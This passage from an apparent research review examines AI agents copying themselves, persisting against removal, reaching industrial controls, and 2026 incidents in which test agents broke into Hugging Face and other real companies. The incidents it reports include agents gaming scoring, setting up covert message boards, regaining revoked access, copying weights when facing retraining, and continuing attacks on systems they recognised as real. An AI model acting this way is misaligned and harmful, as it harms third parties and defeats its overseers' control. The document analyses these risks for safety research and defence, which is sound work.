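| Closed model, if it has ten trillion parameters | 10,000 GB | 160 H100s | The developer blocks the transfer, or somebody stops every copy |

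A report that a model has "replicated" could mean any of these, or that the model installed a different model, as Claude and GPT did in the 2026 experiment.

### Agents told to copy themselves

Pan and colleagues built agents from 32 models and told each one to replicate itself on a second machine. Each agent had ten tries, and 11 of the 32 succeeded at least once. The two best agents each succeeded seven times. One used a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters, and the other used a 33-billion-parameter model from Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family. Another Qwen model, with only 15 billion parameters and small enough to run on a good home computer, succeeded three times.

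The agents had a lot of help. They received working credentials for a service that supplied the second machine on request, with an AI chip and basic software already installed. The weights, the harness and the scripts for starting the model were in a folder on each agent's own machine. Both machines were sealed-off compartments of one physical server. The researchers made the task harder in one way, by leaving some necessary software off the list of requirements so the agents had to work out what was missing.

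A copy counted as a success if the model and harness were both running and the harness answered a greeting. The researchers then deleted everything and started the next try. The reply is good evidence that the copy worked, but it doesn't show whether the copy would still be there a week later.

Ten tries are also too few to separate the models that can do this from those that can't. A model that succeeds 7% of the time has about an even chance of failing all ten, so some of the 21 models that never succeeded might have done so with more tries.

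The team also tried harder variants. In one, the second machine had missing software, a restricted network and too little disk space. In another, nobody had told the agent to copy itself, and it was working on an unrelated task when it came across signs that people meant to shut it down. The researchers recorded at least one successful copy in each variant. These results show that the behaviour is possible under those conditions, but not how common it is.

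RepliBench reported less alarming results the same year. The best models did worst at setting up copies and keeping access to the new machines. The UK AI Security Institute scored each task separately, so no agent had to complete them all in order. It judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the whole sequence unnoticed.

### Adding a break-in

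Air and colleagues at the safety group Palisade Research told each agent to break into a named server it hadn't been given access to, install a model there and get it answering requests. The researchers had built the servers themselves, each with one easily exploited weakness and no defences.

The Qwen agents copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT agents couldn't do that because their weights were in their developers' data centres, so those agents installed the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model instead.

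| Agent | Model it installed | Working copies, excluding refusals | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
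| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |

The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how often it installs another company's model, which is much weaker than Opus. If that model then attacked a similar server, it would succeed about 19% of the time, so both attacks would succeed about 15% of the time. If Opus could copy itself, both would succeed 66% of the time.

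On these easy targets, breaking in was simpler than installing a working model. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 took full control of the server in every run they didn't refuse, but seldom got a working model onto it. Opus 4.6, released nine months after Opus 4, took control in 35 of 36 runs and got a working model onto the server in 29. So nearly all of the improvement came in moving large files and starting software, which is ordinary administrative work. Agents have become much better at such work since February and would probably score higher today.

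The researchers also let copies make further copies. In one demonstration, the smallest Qwen model started on a machine in Canada and spread in turn to machines in the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers ended the run.

Repeated tests with the largest Qwen model showed how fragile such a chain can be. Its copies produced a working copy of their own in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. With one try at each step, the chance of completing all three would be:

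0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001, or one in a thousand

Refusals lower this further. At the third step, the model declined the task in 327 of 421 runs, and when a copy declines, its branch of the chain ends. Refusals are a weak safeguard, though, because anyone with open weights can train the model to stop refusing.

The test left out several obstacles. Every target had suitable chips, which few servers on the internet have, and the agent did not have to find its target. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and well enough equipped. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected the results to look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

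That objection has weakened somewhat since May, because GPT-6.2 Astra took over a carefully protected test network in all 12 of its runs. But Astra is a closed model and can't copy its own weights from outside OpenAI. For now, the agents best at breaking in can't copy themselves. If open models catch up with Astra in the first half of 2027, as the recent gap between open and closed models would suggest, one open-weight model would be able to do both. But that model might be much larger than the Qwen models. A trillion-parameter model needs 16 H100s, and few break-ins would give the agent a machine that could run it.

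### Do the studies contradict each other?

In their October 2026 review, Uuk and colleagues judged the Fudan experiment to be weak evidence that AI agents can replicate themselves and RepliBench to be weak evidence against it. They rated the evidence "speculative" because the two results conflicted.

According to the review, the two results differ because RepliBench tests many separate tasks, while the Fudan experiment tests one task carried through to the end. An agent could easily pass the Fudan test and fail RepliBench. For example, it might be able to set up a model on a machine it has been given but not pass the identity check needed to rent one. Both results can therefore be right, and the "speculative" rating understates how much was already known about copying alone.

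Uuk and colleagues searched for studies only up to August 2025, so they didn't score the Palisade experiment. It would have added a second study in favour, and their rules give a rating of "weakly plausible" when the evidence leans clearly one way. They also report that scoring the original two studies more generously would have produced that rating.

The 2026 experiment probably wouldn't have raised the review's rating any further. The review marks studies down when their conditions differ from real use, and servers with a planted weakness and no defences differ a great deal. It also notes that neither of its two studies had shown an agent replicating over a sustained period while acquiring resources, avoiding detection and expanding its computing power. The 2026 experiment added a break-in and a chain of copies, but didn't test those three things. There is now good evidence that agents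 can copy an open-weight model to an undefended machine, but still very little that they could sustain a population of copies.

### Why staying is a different problem

Unlike installing a copy, keeping it running is an open-ended task, because it requires dealing with whatever happens next, including events that have nothing to do with the agent.

A rented server stops when a payment fails, which can happen because a card has expired. A routine update may restart the machine or change software that the copy relies on. Many keys and certificates expire on a fixed date, and administrators cancel others when an employee leaves. If the copy attacks other computers or sends fraudulent messages, the victims can complain to the company that hosts it, which may suspend the server before investigating.

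An agent on a hijacked machine also risks being noticed by the owner. AI chips are expensive, and people who buy them usually have work for them to do. Owners are likely to investigate if their own jobs slow down or the chips are busy overnight. Some agents in the Fudan experiment shut down other programs that got in their way, which would give an owner another reason to investigate.

Small risks like these add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five such problems has a 5% chance of ending a copy in any month. The copy's chance of lasting a year is:

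0.95⁵ˣ¹² = 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 5%

If the agent could fix nine out of ten of these problems before they ended the copy, the chance would rise to 74%. A copy's survival therefore depends heavily on whether the agent can notice and repair faults over a long period. The agents in the OSWorld 2.0 office tests in June were clearly weak at this. *SOCK* (Chavarria, Raizada and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that grades persistence separately from replication, also found that trouble retaining context was a significant obstacle.

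One experiment did test agents whose copies were being removed. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran each agent as a service on a cluster, a group of machines managed as one system, and told it to keep the service available. An automated process then kept removing running instances of the service. Starting more instances helped only briefly. The lasting solution was to set up a separate service that the process wasn't removing instances from, and the agent had the permissions to do so.

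The researchers tested 21 model variants, with ten runs each. The agents launched at least one new instance in 131 of the 210 runs but completed the move in only 25. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, succeeding in seven of its ten runs, while 14 of the variants never completed the move.

Many of the failures came from misreading the situation. One Qwen agent kept raising the number of instances to nine and watching it fall again. A Claude agent set up a working replacement, saw that the old service was still shrinking, concluded that its plan had failed and set up another.

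An automatic process that doesn't check for new services is about the easiest obstacle an agent could face, since a person trying to remove the agent would also look for its replacement. But these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do much better on the same test.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, used the same test to study whether models tend to replicate themselves. They concluded that more than half of the models had a pronounced tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication", because the agents often created more instances than they needed. That is a strong description, given that the agents had orders to keep a service available and that a human administrator would normally try adding instances first. The surplus could easily reflect poor judgement rather than an effort to survive. For closed models such as Claude,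 each instance was also only another harness that depended on the developer's servers.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the threat of shutdown can make agents ignore limits. In a second test, where the service was overloaded, OpenAI's o4-mini added instances in nine of ten runs. It did so in two of ten when told not to use the cluster's resources, and in three of ten when also told that it would be replaced if it failed. The difference of one run between those last two results could easily be chance.

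Their finding that models make fewer surplus copies when they reason before acting is also uncertain. With an overloaded service, one Qwen model made too many copies in eight of ten runs with reasoning and in all ten without it. For the same model in the removal test, Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues report the same two sets of results but differ on which set came from runs with reasoning.

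The UK AI Security Institute reported in late 2025 that it had seen no model spontaneously try to replicate in its tests. Models have tried under special conditions. In an experiment cited by Air and colleagues, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. The experiment tested whether the model would take an opportunity the researchers had given it, not whether it could get past a company's security.

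### Could anyone shut the copies down?

Clymer, Wijk and Barnes's 2024 report for METR also found "no decisive barrier" to an agent surviving shutdown. Air and colleagues similarly argue that once an agent has left the machine it started on and begun to spread, there is "no single off switch", only a scattered and growing population of copies that nobody owns. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, goes further in a remark that Futurism quotes. He thinks we are rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers around the world.

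A comment quoted in the forum post *How do you shut down an escaped model?* argues that self-copying agents would have to operate "at the fringes of human society" and constantly fight off efforts to find them. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, AI consultant Jeff Watkins says it is not currently feasible for a model as powerful as Claude Mythos to replicate itself because it needs too much hardware. Experts also told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious.

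The disagreement is partly about what a shutdown requires. Suppose each copy makes *b* new copies a month on average, and defenders remove copies at a rate of *d* a month, so that a copy lasts 1/*d* months on average. If *b* is smaller than *d*, the population eventually dies out. If *b* is larger, a population that starts with *n* copies can still die out by bad luck, with probability:

(*d* / *b*)ⁿ

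If each copy makes an average of two new copies a month and is removed at an average rate of one a month, a population that starts with one copy has a 50% chance of dying out, while one that starts with ten has about a 0.1% chance. This supports the worry about dispersed agents, because an established population is very unlikely to disappear by chance.

But the formula holds only if defenders find each copy independently and never get better at it. If defenders learned from one copy how to recognise the rest, and the removal rate rose to three a month, the population would shrink by about 63% a month, and a thousand copies would fall to about one after seven months. Defenders can succeed without an off switch or a list of every copy if they keep removing copies faster than the copies multiply. Ladish's "no one" is therefore too strong unless the agents can also change enough to stay ahead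 of what defenders learn.

Air and colleagues have some evidence that an agent could copy itself faster than companies could remove the copies, at least at first. Each copy in their experiment took 30 to 60 minutes, while they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. This comparison probably exaggerates the agent's advantage. An agent that doubled its numbers every hour would have more than a million copies after 20 hours, but it would run out of suitable machines long before that. Its growth would depend mainly on how quickly it could find or rent new ones. The ten-day figure also covers intrusions in general, many of which use far less computing power than a language model does and so are probably harder to notice. At an AI company, though, large transfers and busy chips are normal, so a copy could be harder to spot there than at a business that does little computing.

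Defenders also need the legal right to shut the agent down. *How do you shut down an escaped model?* raises the question of whether a cloud provider that learned of a rogue AI on its servers could legally turn it off. In many cases this right should be clear, because the owner of a hijacked machine can disconnect it, and cloud contracts commonly let the provider suspend accounts for fraud, abuse or unpaid bills.

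*Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI?*, another forum post, describes a harder case, in which an agent earns its money legitimately through freelance work or by selling a software service. The agent would be much harder to detect because no victim would complain and a provider paid on time would have little reason to investigate. If copies were spread over several countries, shutting them down would also require persuading a separate provider or authority in each.

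The dispute matters most for open-weight models that run on one or two chips. A developer can cut off every copy of a hosted model if it can tell which requests come from those copies. Running a thousand copies of a stolen ten-trillion-parameter model would take 160,000 H100s, which would be extremely hard to hide. Small open models can spread much more widely, and Air and colleagues estimate that the two smaller Qwen models that succeeded would fit on a high-end home graphics card. But small models are also the least able to earn money, repair faults and avoid notice, so how long their copies could survive depends largely on how quickly small models improve at these tasks.

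## Does control of computers give control of power, water or factories?

An agent that takes over a water company's office computers can read email and stop bills going out, but it usually can't open a valve. Industrial control systems normally sit on separate networks, and the machinery has protections that don't depend on computer security. By October 2026, agents had crossed into an industrial network in a laboratory and moved equipment. The FBI's December warning about AI-enabled attacks on real organisations describes data theft and mentions no physical effects.

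### From the office to the pump

Engineers often describe the separation with the Purdue model, which sorts an organisation's computers into levels by how close they are to the machinery. ClearanceJobs reports that American and Australian agencies used this model to organise their guidance on AI in industrial systems.

| Level | What it contains | Example in a water company |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Connections to the outside world | Customer website |
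| 4 | Office computers | Email and billing |
| 3.5 | Buffer zone between office and plant | Server that passes on production figures |
| 3 | Systems for running the whole site | Work schedules and records for the treatment works |
| 2 | Operators' screens | Display of tank levels, with buttons for the pumps |
| 1 | Controllers | Small computer that starts a pump when a tank runs low |
| 0 | Sensors and machinery | Level gauge, pump, valve |

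In a company that separates its networks well, office computers can't send messages directly to the plant. They exchange data with the buffer zone, which passes on only what the company has approved. Few companies cut the connection completely, because managers want production figures and suppliers want to service their equipment remotely.

The quality of this separation varies widely. Discussing a 2026 report by the security company Dragos on industrial attacks, the security training organisation SANS says attackers moved quickly from entry to impact in networks with few internal barriers, while the same intrusions were "slower, louder, and easier to manage" in well-designed networks. Weak separation was still widespread.

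An agent that reached the industrial control network would find unfamiliar equipment. Industrial machinery often stays in service for decades, so one site may combine controllers from several manufacturers and periods, set up by engineers who have since retired. Two water treatment plants owned by the same company can differ enough that an attack prepared for one fails at the other. However, older equipment can also be easier to attack, because its designers often didn't expect anyone hostile on the network.

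The agent would also need to understand the physical process. A controller might hold a value of 40 under a short code, and the agent would have to work out whether that meant a temperature, a percentage or a pump number, then predict what would happen if the value changed. Suppose a town's water tank holds 4,000 cubic metres and the town uses 500 an hour. If the agent stopped the pumps when the tank was full, staff would have eight hours to restart them before the taps ran dry. Electricity grids store much less, so customers would notice an interruption in supply within seconds.

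Safety devices limit what the agent can do even if it fully controls the computers. A mechanical relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever command the controller sends. Other safety devices are small computers, which engineers try to keep separate from the main control system. These give less protection if the company has put them on the same network as that system for convenience.

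Staff can often run the plant by hand. They can go to a pump, switch it to local control and ignore the control-room screens. An agent on the network can't stop them, but a company with few staff and many remote sites may need hours to reach every site.

AI probably weakens some of these obstacles more than others. A capable agent can read the manual for an old controller in seconds, so varied equipment should protect a plant less than it did when every attack needed a human specialist. Relief valves and hand-operated switches work as well against an agent as against a person.

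Retries are also more dangerous for an agent in a working plant. Suppose each attempt to change a process has a 30% chance of success. In a laboratory where failure costs nothing, the agent eventually succeeds. In a plant where half of its failures trip a machine and bring an engineer who ends the intrusion, the chance of getting caught is 35% per attempt. By the retry formula given earlier, the agent succeeds only 46% of the time:

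0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35) ≈ 0.46

### "Cooling Tower" and a laboratory with real equipment

AISI's industrial range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on the kind of control technology found in power plants and factories. The agent has to get through ordinary computer systems before it reaches the industrial ones.

Agents did badly at first. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the newest models available in February 2026 completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third. They were still the first models to complete any steps reliably.

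The first version of Mythos Preview also failed in April. It got stuck in the office part of the range, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. GPT-5.5 failed at the same stage, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. These failures are therefore evidence about the models' skill on ordinary networks, and reveal almost nothing about what they could have done with a controller.

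The newer version of Mythos Preview then became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be between about 7% and 65%. But even one completion shows that the model could carry out the industrial steps.

Like "The Last Ones", "Cooling Tower" has no defenders, and AISI gives the agent its initial access. "Cooling Tower" is also a simulation, so a mistake can't damage a real pump or bring an engineer to the control room.

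Later models would probably get through the office steps more easily, since GPT-6.2 Astra took over the much better-protected Zero Energy network. But Zero Energy has no industrial part, and the agent only had to recover one piece of an administrator's secret data, according to Zorz. Its success makes it more plausible that an agent could cross from an office network into a plant, but the exercise didn't test that step.

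The consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models on industrial systems in an isolated laboratory with physical equipment. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. They navigated unfamiliar industrial systems, changed approach when something blocked them, and moved equipment within minutes. In one case, a model starting from a compromised system at the edge of the network reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

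This is the strongest public evidence that unfamiliar equipment no longer offers much protection by itself. Booz Allen sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results, but these results are consistent with the progress on AISI's ranges. They concern the second level in the dental practice example, the right to change things. Running a water supply for a month while its engineers try to regain control would be much harder than moving a machine once.

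The 16 minutes would also be a poor estimate for a real company, because the time to cross a network depends on how well the owner has separated its parts, and a laboratory reproduces only one arrangement. The figure matters more for how quickly defenders need to react, since a company that relies on a person to read an alert and disconnect the plant may have less time than its emergency plan assumes.

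### What human attackers achieved

Human attackers have disrupted physical infrastructure several times, and three well-documented cases show how far disruption can be from lasting control.

On December 23, 2015, attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. They had entered the companies' office networks at least six months earlier and used the time to learn how the companies operated their grids. Staff drove to the substations and restored power by hand within one to six hours. The attackers had also damaged the companies' computers, so the control centres still weren't fully working two months later.

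Almost a year after the first attack, attackers struck a transmission substation near Kyiv and cut off power equal to roughly a fifth of the city's demand. This time they used software that sent commands to grid equipment automatically. Engineers restored the supply by hand in a little over an hour. Dragos later concluded that the attackers had probably also wanted to cause lasting physical damage, but that mistakes in their software had prevented it. This part of the attack required the most knowledge of the equipment, and it failed even though the team was well resourced and had experience with Ukraine's grid.

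In 2021, criminals disrupted the Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the American East Coast, without controlling any industrial equipment. They encrypted data on the company's office network and demanded a ransom. Colonial shut down the pipeline because it feared that the attack would spread to the control systems. It began restarting the pipeline five days later, after paying about $4.4 million.

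| Attack | Known preparation | Physical effect | Who stopped the supply | Time until supply began to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | At least six months inside the networks | 225,000 customers without power | The attackers | One to six hours |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Software written for grid equipment | About a fifth of Kyiv's demand cut off | The attackers | A little over an hour |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | About a week inside the network | Main East Coast fuel pipeline shut | The company | Five days |

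The attack that took the least preparation stopped supply for the longest time. The pipeline carried about 2.5 million barrels a day, so the five-day shutdown left roughly 12.5 million barrels of fuel undelivered. An agent that could attack only office networks could therefore still cause serious physical disruption if the owner depended on those networks or didn't trust their separation from the control systems. The harm would depend partly on how the owner responded.

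But the attackers did not keep control in any of the three cases. The Ukrainian companies regained it by switching from computers to manual operation, and Colonial never lost control of its pipeline equipment.

Physical control is also hard to use without revealing it. An agent hidden in a billing system might copy records for months without anyone noticing, but if it turned off the power, every customer would notice. To keep control of a plant, it would have to avoid interfering with it, make changes too small to notice, or rely on threats. An agent running on local computers would also have a reason to keep the grid working, since it would need the electricity.

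These cases may make recovery look easier than it would be elsewhere. The Ukrainian power companies still had manual switches and staff who knew how to use them. A more automated company might have fewer of both. Damage to large machinery would also take far longer than a few hours to repair. Manufacturers often build large transformers to order, for example, and delivery can take a year or more.

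### What officials attribute to AI

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (December 5, 2026) warns that attackers have run AI-enabled campaigns around the world since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that an executive order directs the agency to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the title isn't a judgement about how capable the systems are.

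According to the FBI, attackers use AI to speed up several phases of an intrusion, from first exploring a network to taking data out of it. The FBI associates AI with quick decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, and the use of newly discovered credentials. It also says these attacks combine several small configuration mistakes to gain administrative control. Agents behaved in much the same way on the test networks.

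The FBI says that the campaigns targeted "multiple critical infrastructure sectors", but a campaign could fit that description without involving an industrial control system. The American government counts 16 sectors as critical infrastructure, including banking and government itself as well as power and water, and the only two targets the FBI names are government and law enforcement.

Monitum OT's *FBI warns attackers use autonomous AI against infrastructure and government* (2026), a brief for people who protect industrial sites, places the activity the FBI describes at levels 4 and 5 of the Purdue model, the office network and its connections to the outside. According to the brief, attackers can reach the remote-access routes at level 3.5 from there. This is an editor's interpretation of the FBI's warning, not a finding about any victim, but it fits the warning.

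People still chose the targets and supervised the work in these attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Hacker News. The campaigns therefore count as directed attacks and give no sign of an agent seeking control of infrastructure for itself.

The scale is unclear. The FBI gave no number of incidents and named no victims or culprits. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks on federal, state and local bodies and critical infrastructure organisations that involved automated AI tools. ThreatRoundup also reports 8,427 internet-visible control panels for one such tool, 90% of which first appeared after the site hosting the tool's code had removed it. Removing the code therefore didn't stop the tool from spreading, but some of the panels belonged to researchers and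 legitimate testers, so the count doesn't measure the number of attacks.

Outages are also poor evidence of an attack. Skinner writes that officials blamed technical failures for most of a series of outages at American agencies and companies that autumn, in the weeks before the warning. The Department of Agriculture did report a security incident.

The lack of reported physical effects is only mildly reassuring. According to an earlier FBI alert, attackers had been using the tool since at least August, about four months before the December warning. The attackers in Ukraine spent at least six months inside the networks before they cut the power. Some of the current intruders could be preparing something similar, although most people who steal data probably want only the data.

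### When the operator connects the agent

An agent doesn't have to break into a plant if the owner connects it to the controls. Some owners have already given AI systems this kind of control. In 2018, Google let an AI system directly control the cooling in some of its data centres, instead of only advising staff. In early 2022, another system ran part of a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days. Engineers built each system for a single process, so neither was an AI agent in the sense used here, and neither could have opened a bank account or rented a server.

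Language models are now used closer to the machinery than they were then. Siemens, the German engineering company, sells an assistant that writes code for industrial controllers. An engineer is supposed to check the code before a machine runs it, so the assistant's influence on the plant depends on how carefully the engineer checks. In announcing a survey of industrial organisations in October, SANS (2026) described "AI systems now connected to the control systems themselves". A security company sponsored the event, and the announcement gives no figures for how common such connections are.

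Connecting an agent to a control system gives it the access that network separation is meant to prevent. The agent has valid credentials, a description of the equipment and permission to send commands. The remaining protections are limits on those commands, independent safety devices and the people on site.

Google's cooling system operated within such limits. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors and chose new settings. The local control system checked those settings against limits set by the operators, who could take back control at any time. At that pace, a system makes 288 decisions a day. If one in 10,000 were badly wrong, there would be one about every 35 days, so a plant meant to run for years has to be able to withstand some bad decisions.

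In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries issued official advice, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They warn that a model of an industrial process can drift over time. For example, a model that learned how a pump behaved when new may give worse and worse instructions as the pump wears out, even without an attack. The other risk they single out is that AI could lead staff or systems to bypass safety processes.

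Under the four principles summarised by Cyber Compliance Watch, operators should understand the risks particular to AI and consider carefully whether a given use justifies them. They should set up governance that includes continuous testing and audits. They should also keep people in oversight and include AI in their incident response plans. The principles are guidance for owners who want to use AI responsibly, and most of the decisions are left to those owners.

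The FBI's December advice warns that attackers can hide instructions in an email, invoice or customer request, and that an AI tool that reads the message may follow them. It recommends that any internal system that reads untrusted outside information be unable to change system settings without a person's approval. An agent that reads suppliers' emails and adjusts pumps without approval would break this rule. Its owner could split the work between two agents, but would still have to stop the first from passing hidden instructions to the second.

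Human approval protects a plant only if the person can judge what they are approving. An operator can check three proposals a day against the state of the plant, but with 288 a day they will probably start approving them by habit, especially after several months without a mistake.

Letting an agent run a plant could also make the agent hard to remove, even if it did nothing to resist. Ukrainian engineers could do without their computers because they still knew how to run the grid by hand. A company that had relied on an agent for years might have lost that knowledge, and might hesitate to disconnect an agent it no longer trusted. Regular practice at running the plant without the agent would preserve the staff's skills and show whether the company can still switch the agent off.

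## What happened when agents reached real systems in 2026?

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted on real systems that nobody had told them to target during hacking tests. In the most serious case, agents running inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained administrator access to parts of its computing systems. Most of the agents stopped for unexplained reasons, and Hugging Face locked out the rest. Researchers disagree about whether these incidents were mainly accidents of test design, evidence that the models' training had gone wrong, or a large step towards agents taking over an AI company.

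### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a flag. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped investigate the incident, says OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. The test's makers estimate that roughly 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, because the weakness isn't serious enough to get an agent to the flag.

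OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and it let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Greenblatt (2026), another of the investigators, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

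The trouble began in May, during training on tasks unrelated to hacking. An agent couldn't reach a database file it needed, so it left a note for other agents in an internal service that supplied them with software. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the agents had a message board there that nobody at OpenAI had set up.

A team at OpenAI saw some of this activity in late May. On June 27, a monitoring alert led staff to agents using the message board during an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later, heavy traffic from the agents made the service fail. OpenAI then removed the access agents had gained and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. By the next day, agents had set up a new message board.

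The agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the software around them, then began attacking Hugging Face on July 11. Over three days, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from initial access to one part of the system to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

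Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board by July 13, with more than 70,000 messages and files posted among them. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. They divided the work among themselves. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that took them on often passed parts to others. Their cooperation was far from perfect, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent complaining that others had blocked its work and ignored requests to pause.

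On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had attacked Hugging Face to obtain solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents that attacked it instead wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check and they could have submitted their flags straight away.

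Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the AI system that sorts the company's security alerts, which had connected several signals. Staff then tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack material. The staff ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it still didn't know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI worked that out on July 20, while investigating a different alert.

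According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, most of the agents, including the coordinators, stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 UTC on July 12, and nobody knows why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. Because most had already stopped, this is weak evidence that Hugging Face could have removed all 700.

Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets. The agents took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and they copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and in August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI.

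### Losing and regaining access at OpenAI

The agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems. This part of the incident is more informative about lasting control, because OpenAI removed the agents' access and they regained it.

The July 5 clean-up removed the agents' administrator access to the software service and wiped their message board. The agents had a new board within three days and new administrator credentials by July 13. On July 19, agents in a separate test, running a different model, found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to restore administrator access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

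Access passed from one run to the next through what the agents left behind, so no single agent had to keep running. The researchers couldn't have measured this in the replication experiments, because they deleted everything between tries. If a company ends a run but leaves its traces in place, later agents may carry on from there.

On July 5, though, OpenAI hadn't understood what it was dealing with. From July 20 it made a much more determined effort, blocking the test, cutting off most of the agents' network connections and removing 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By July 23 it had shut down all work with the research model's family, except for one little-used version that it found six days later. Its report, published in late August, doesn't mention the agents returning. In the terms of the dental practice example, the agents kept control after a partial clean-up, but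 there is no evidence that they kept it once the owner knew they were there.

### Three Claude models, three reactions

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days after OpenAI's announcement. It found that a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems in six of 141,006 runs. The six runs made up three incidents, each with a different model and a different victim. All took place in capture-the-flag exercises that Anthropic ran with Irregular, and in each the model had been wrongly told that it had no internet access.

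In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. It broke into the real company's systems, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real, but it carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

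Claude Mythos 5 used the account it had struggled to open to publish a malicious software package. Early in the run, it had noted that this would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then convinced itself that the internet wasn't real, partly because the computer gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the setting was staged. The package was available for about an hour before the registry's own security checks removed it, and fifteen real systems ran it in that time. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used to get further into the company's systems.

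The third model, an internal research model, couldn't reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 real ones and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic and Irregular did not notice the intrusions at the time, and neither did the two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact when it published its account. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest incident, which dates from April. The lack of detection is more worrying because the models used only basic techniques.

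Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The total presumably includes many runs in which the model never came across a real company, so this rate doesn't measure how likely Claude is to attack one when it can. The newest model was the only one to stop. Better training might explain this, but Anthropic warns that three incidents in different circumstances are not a controlled comparison.

### AISI's test

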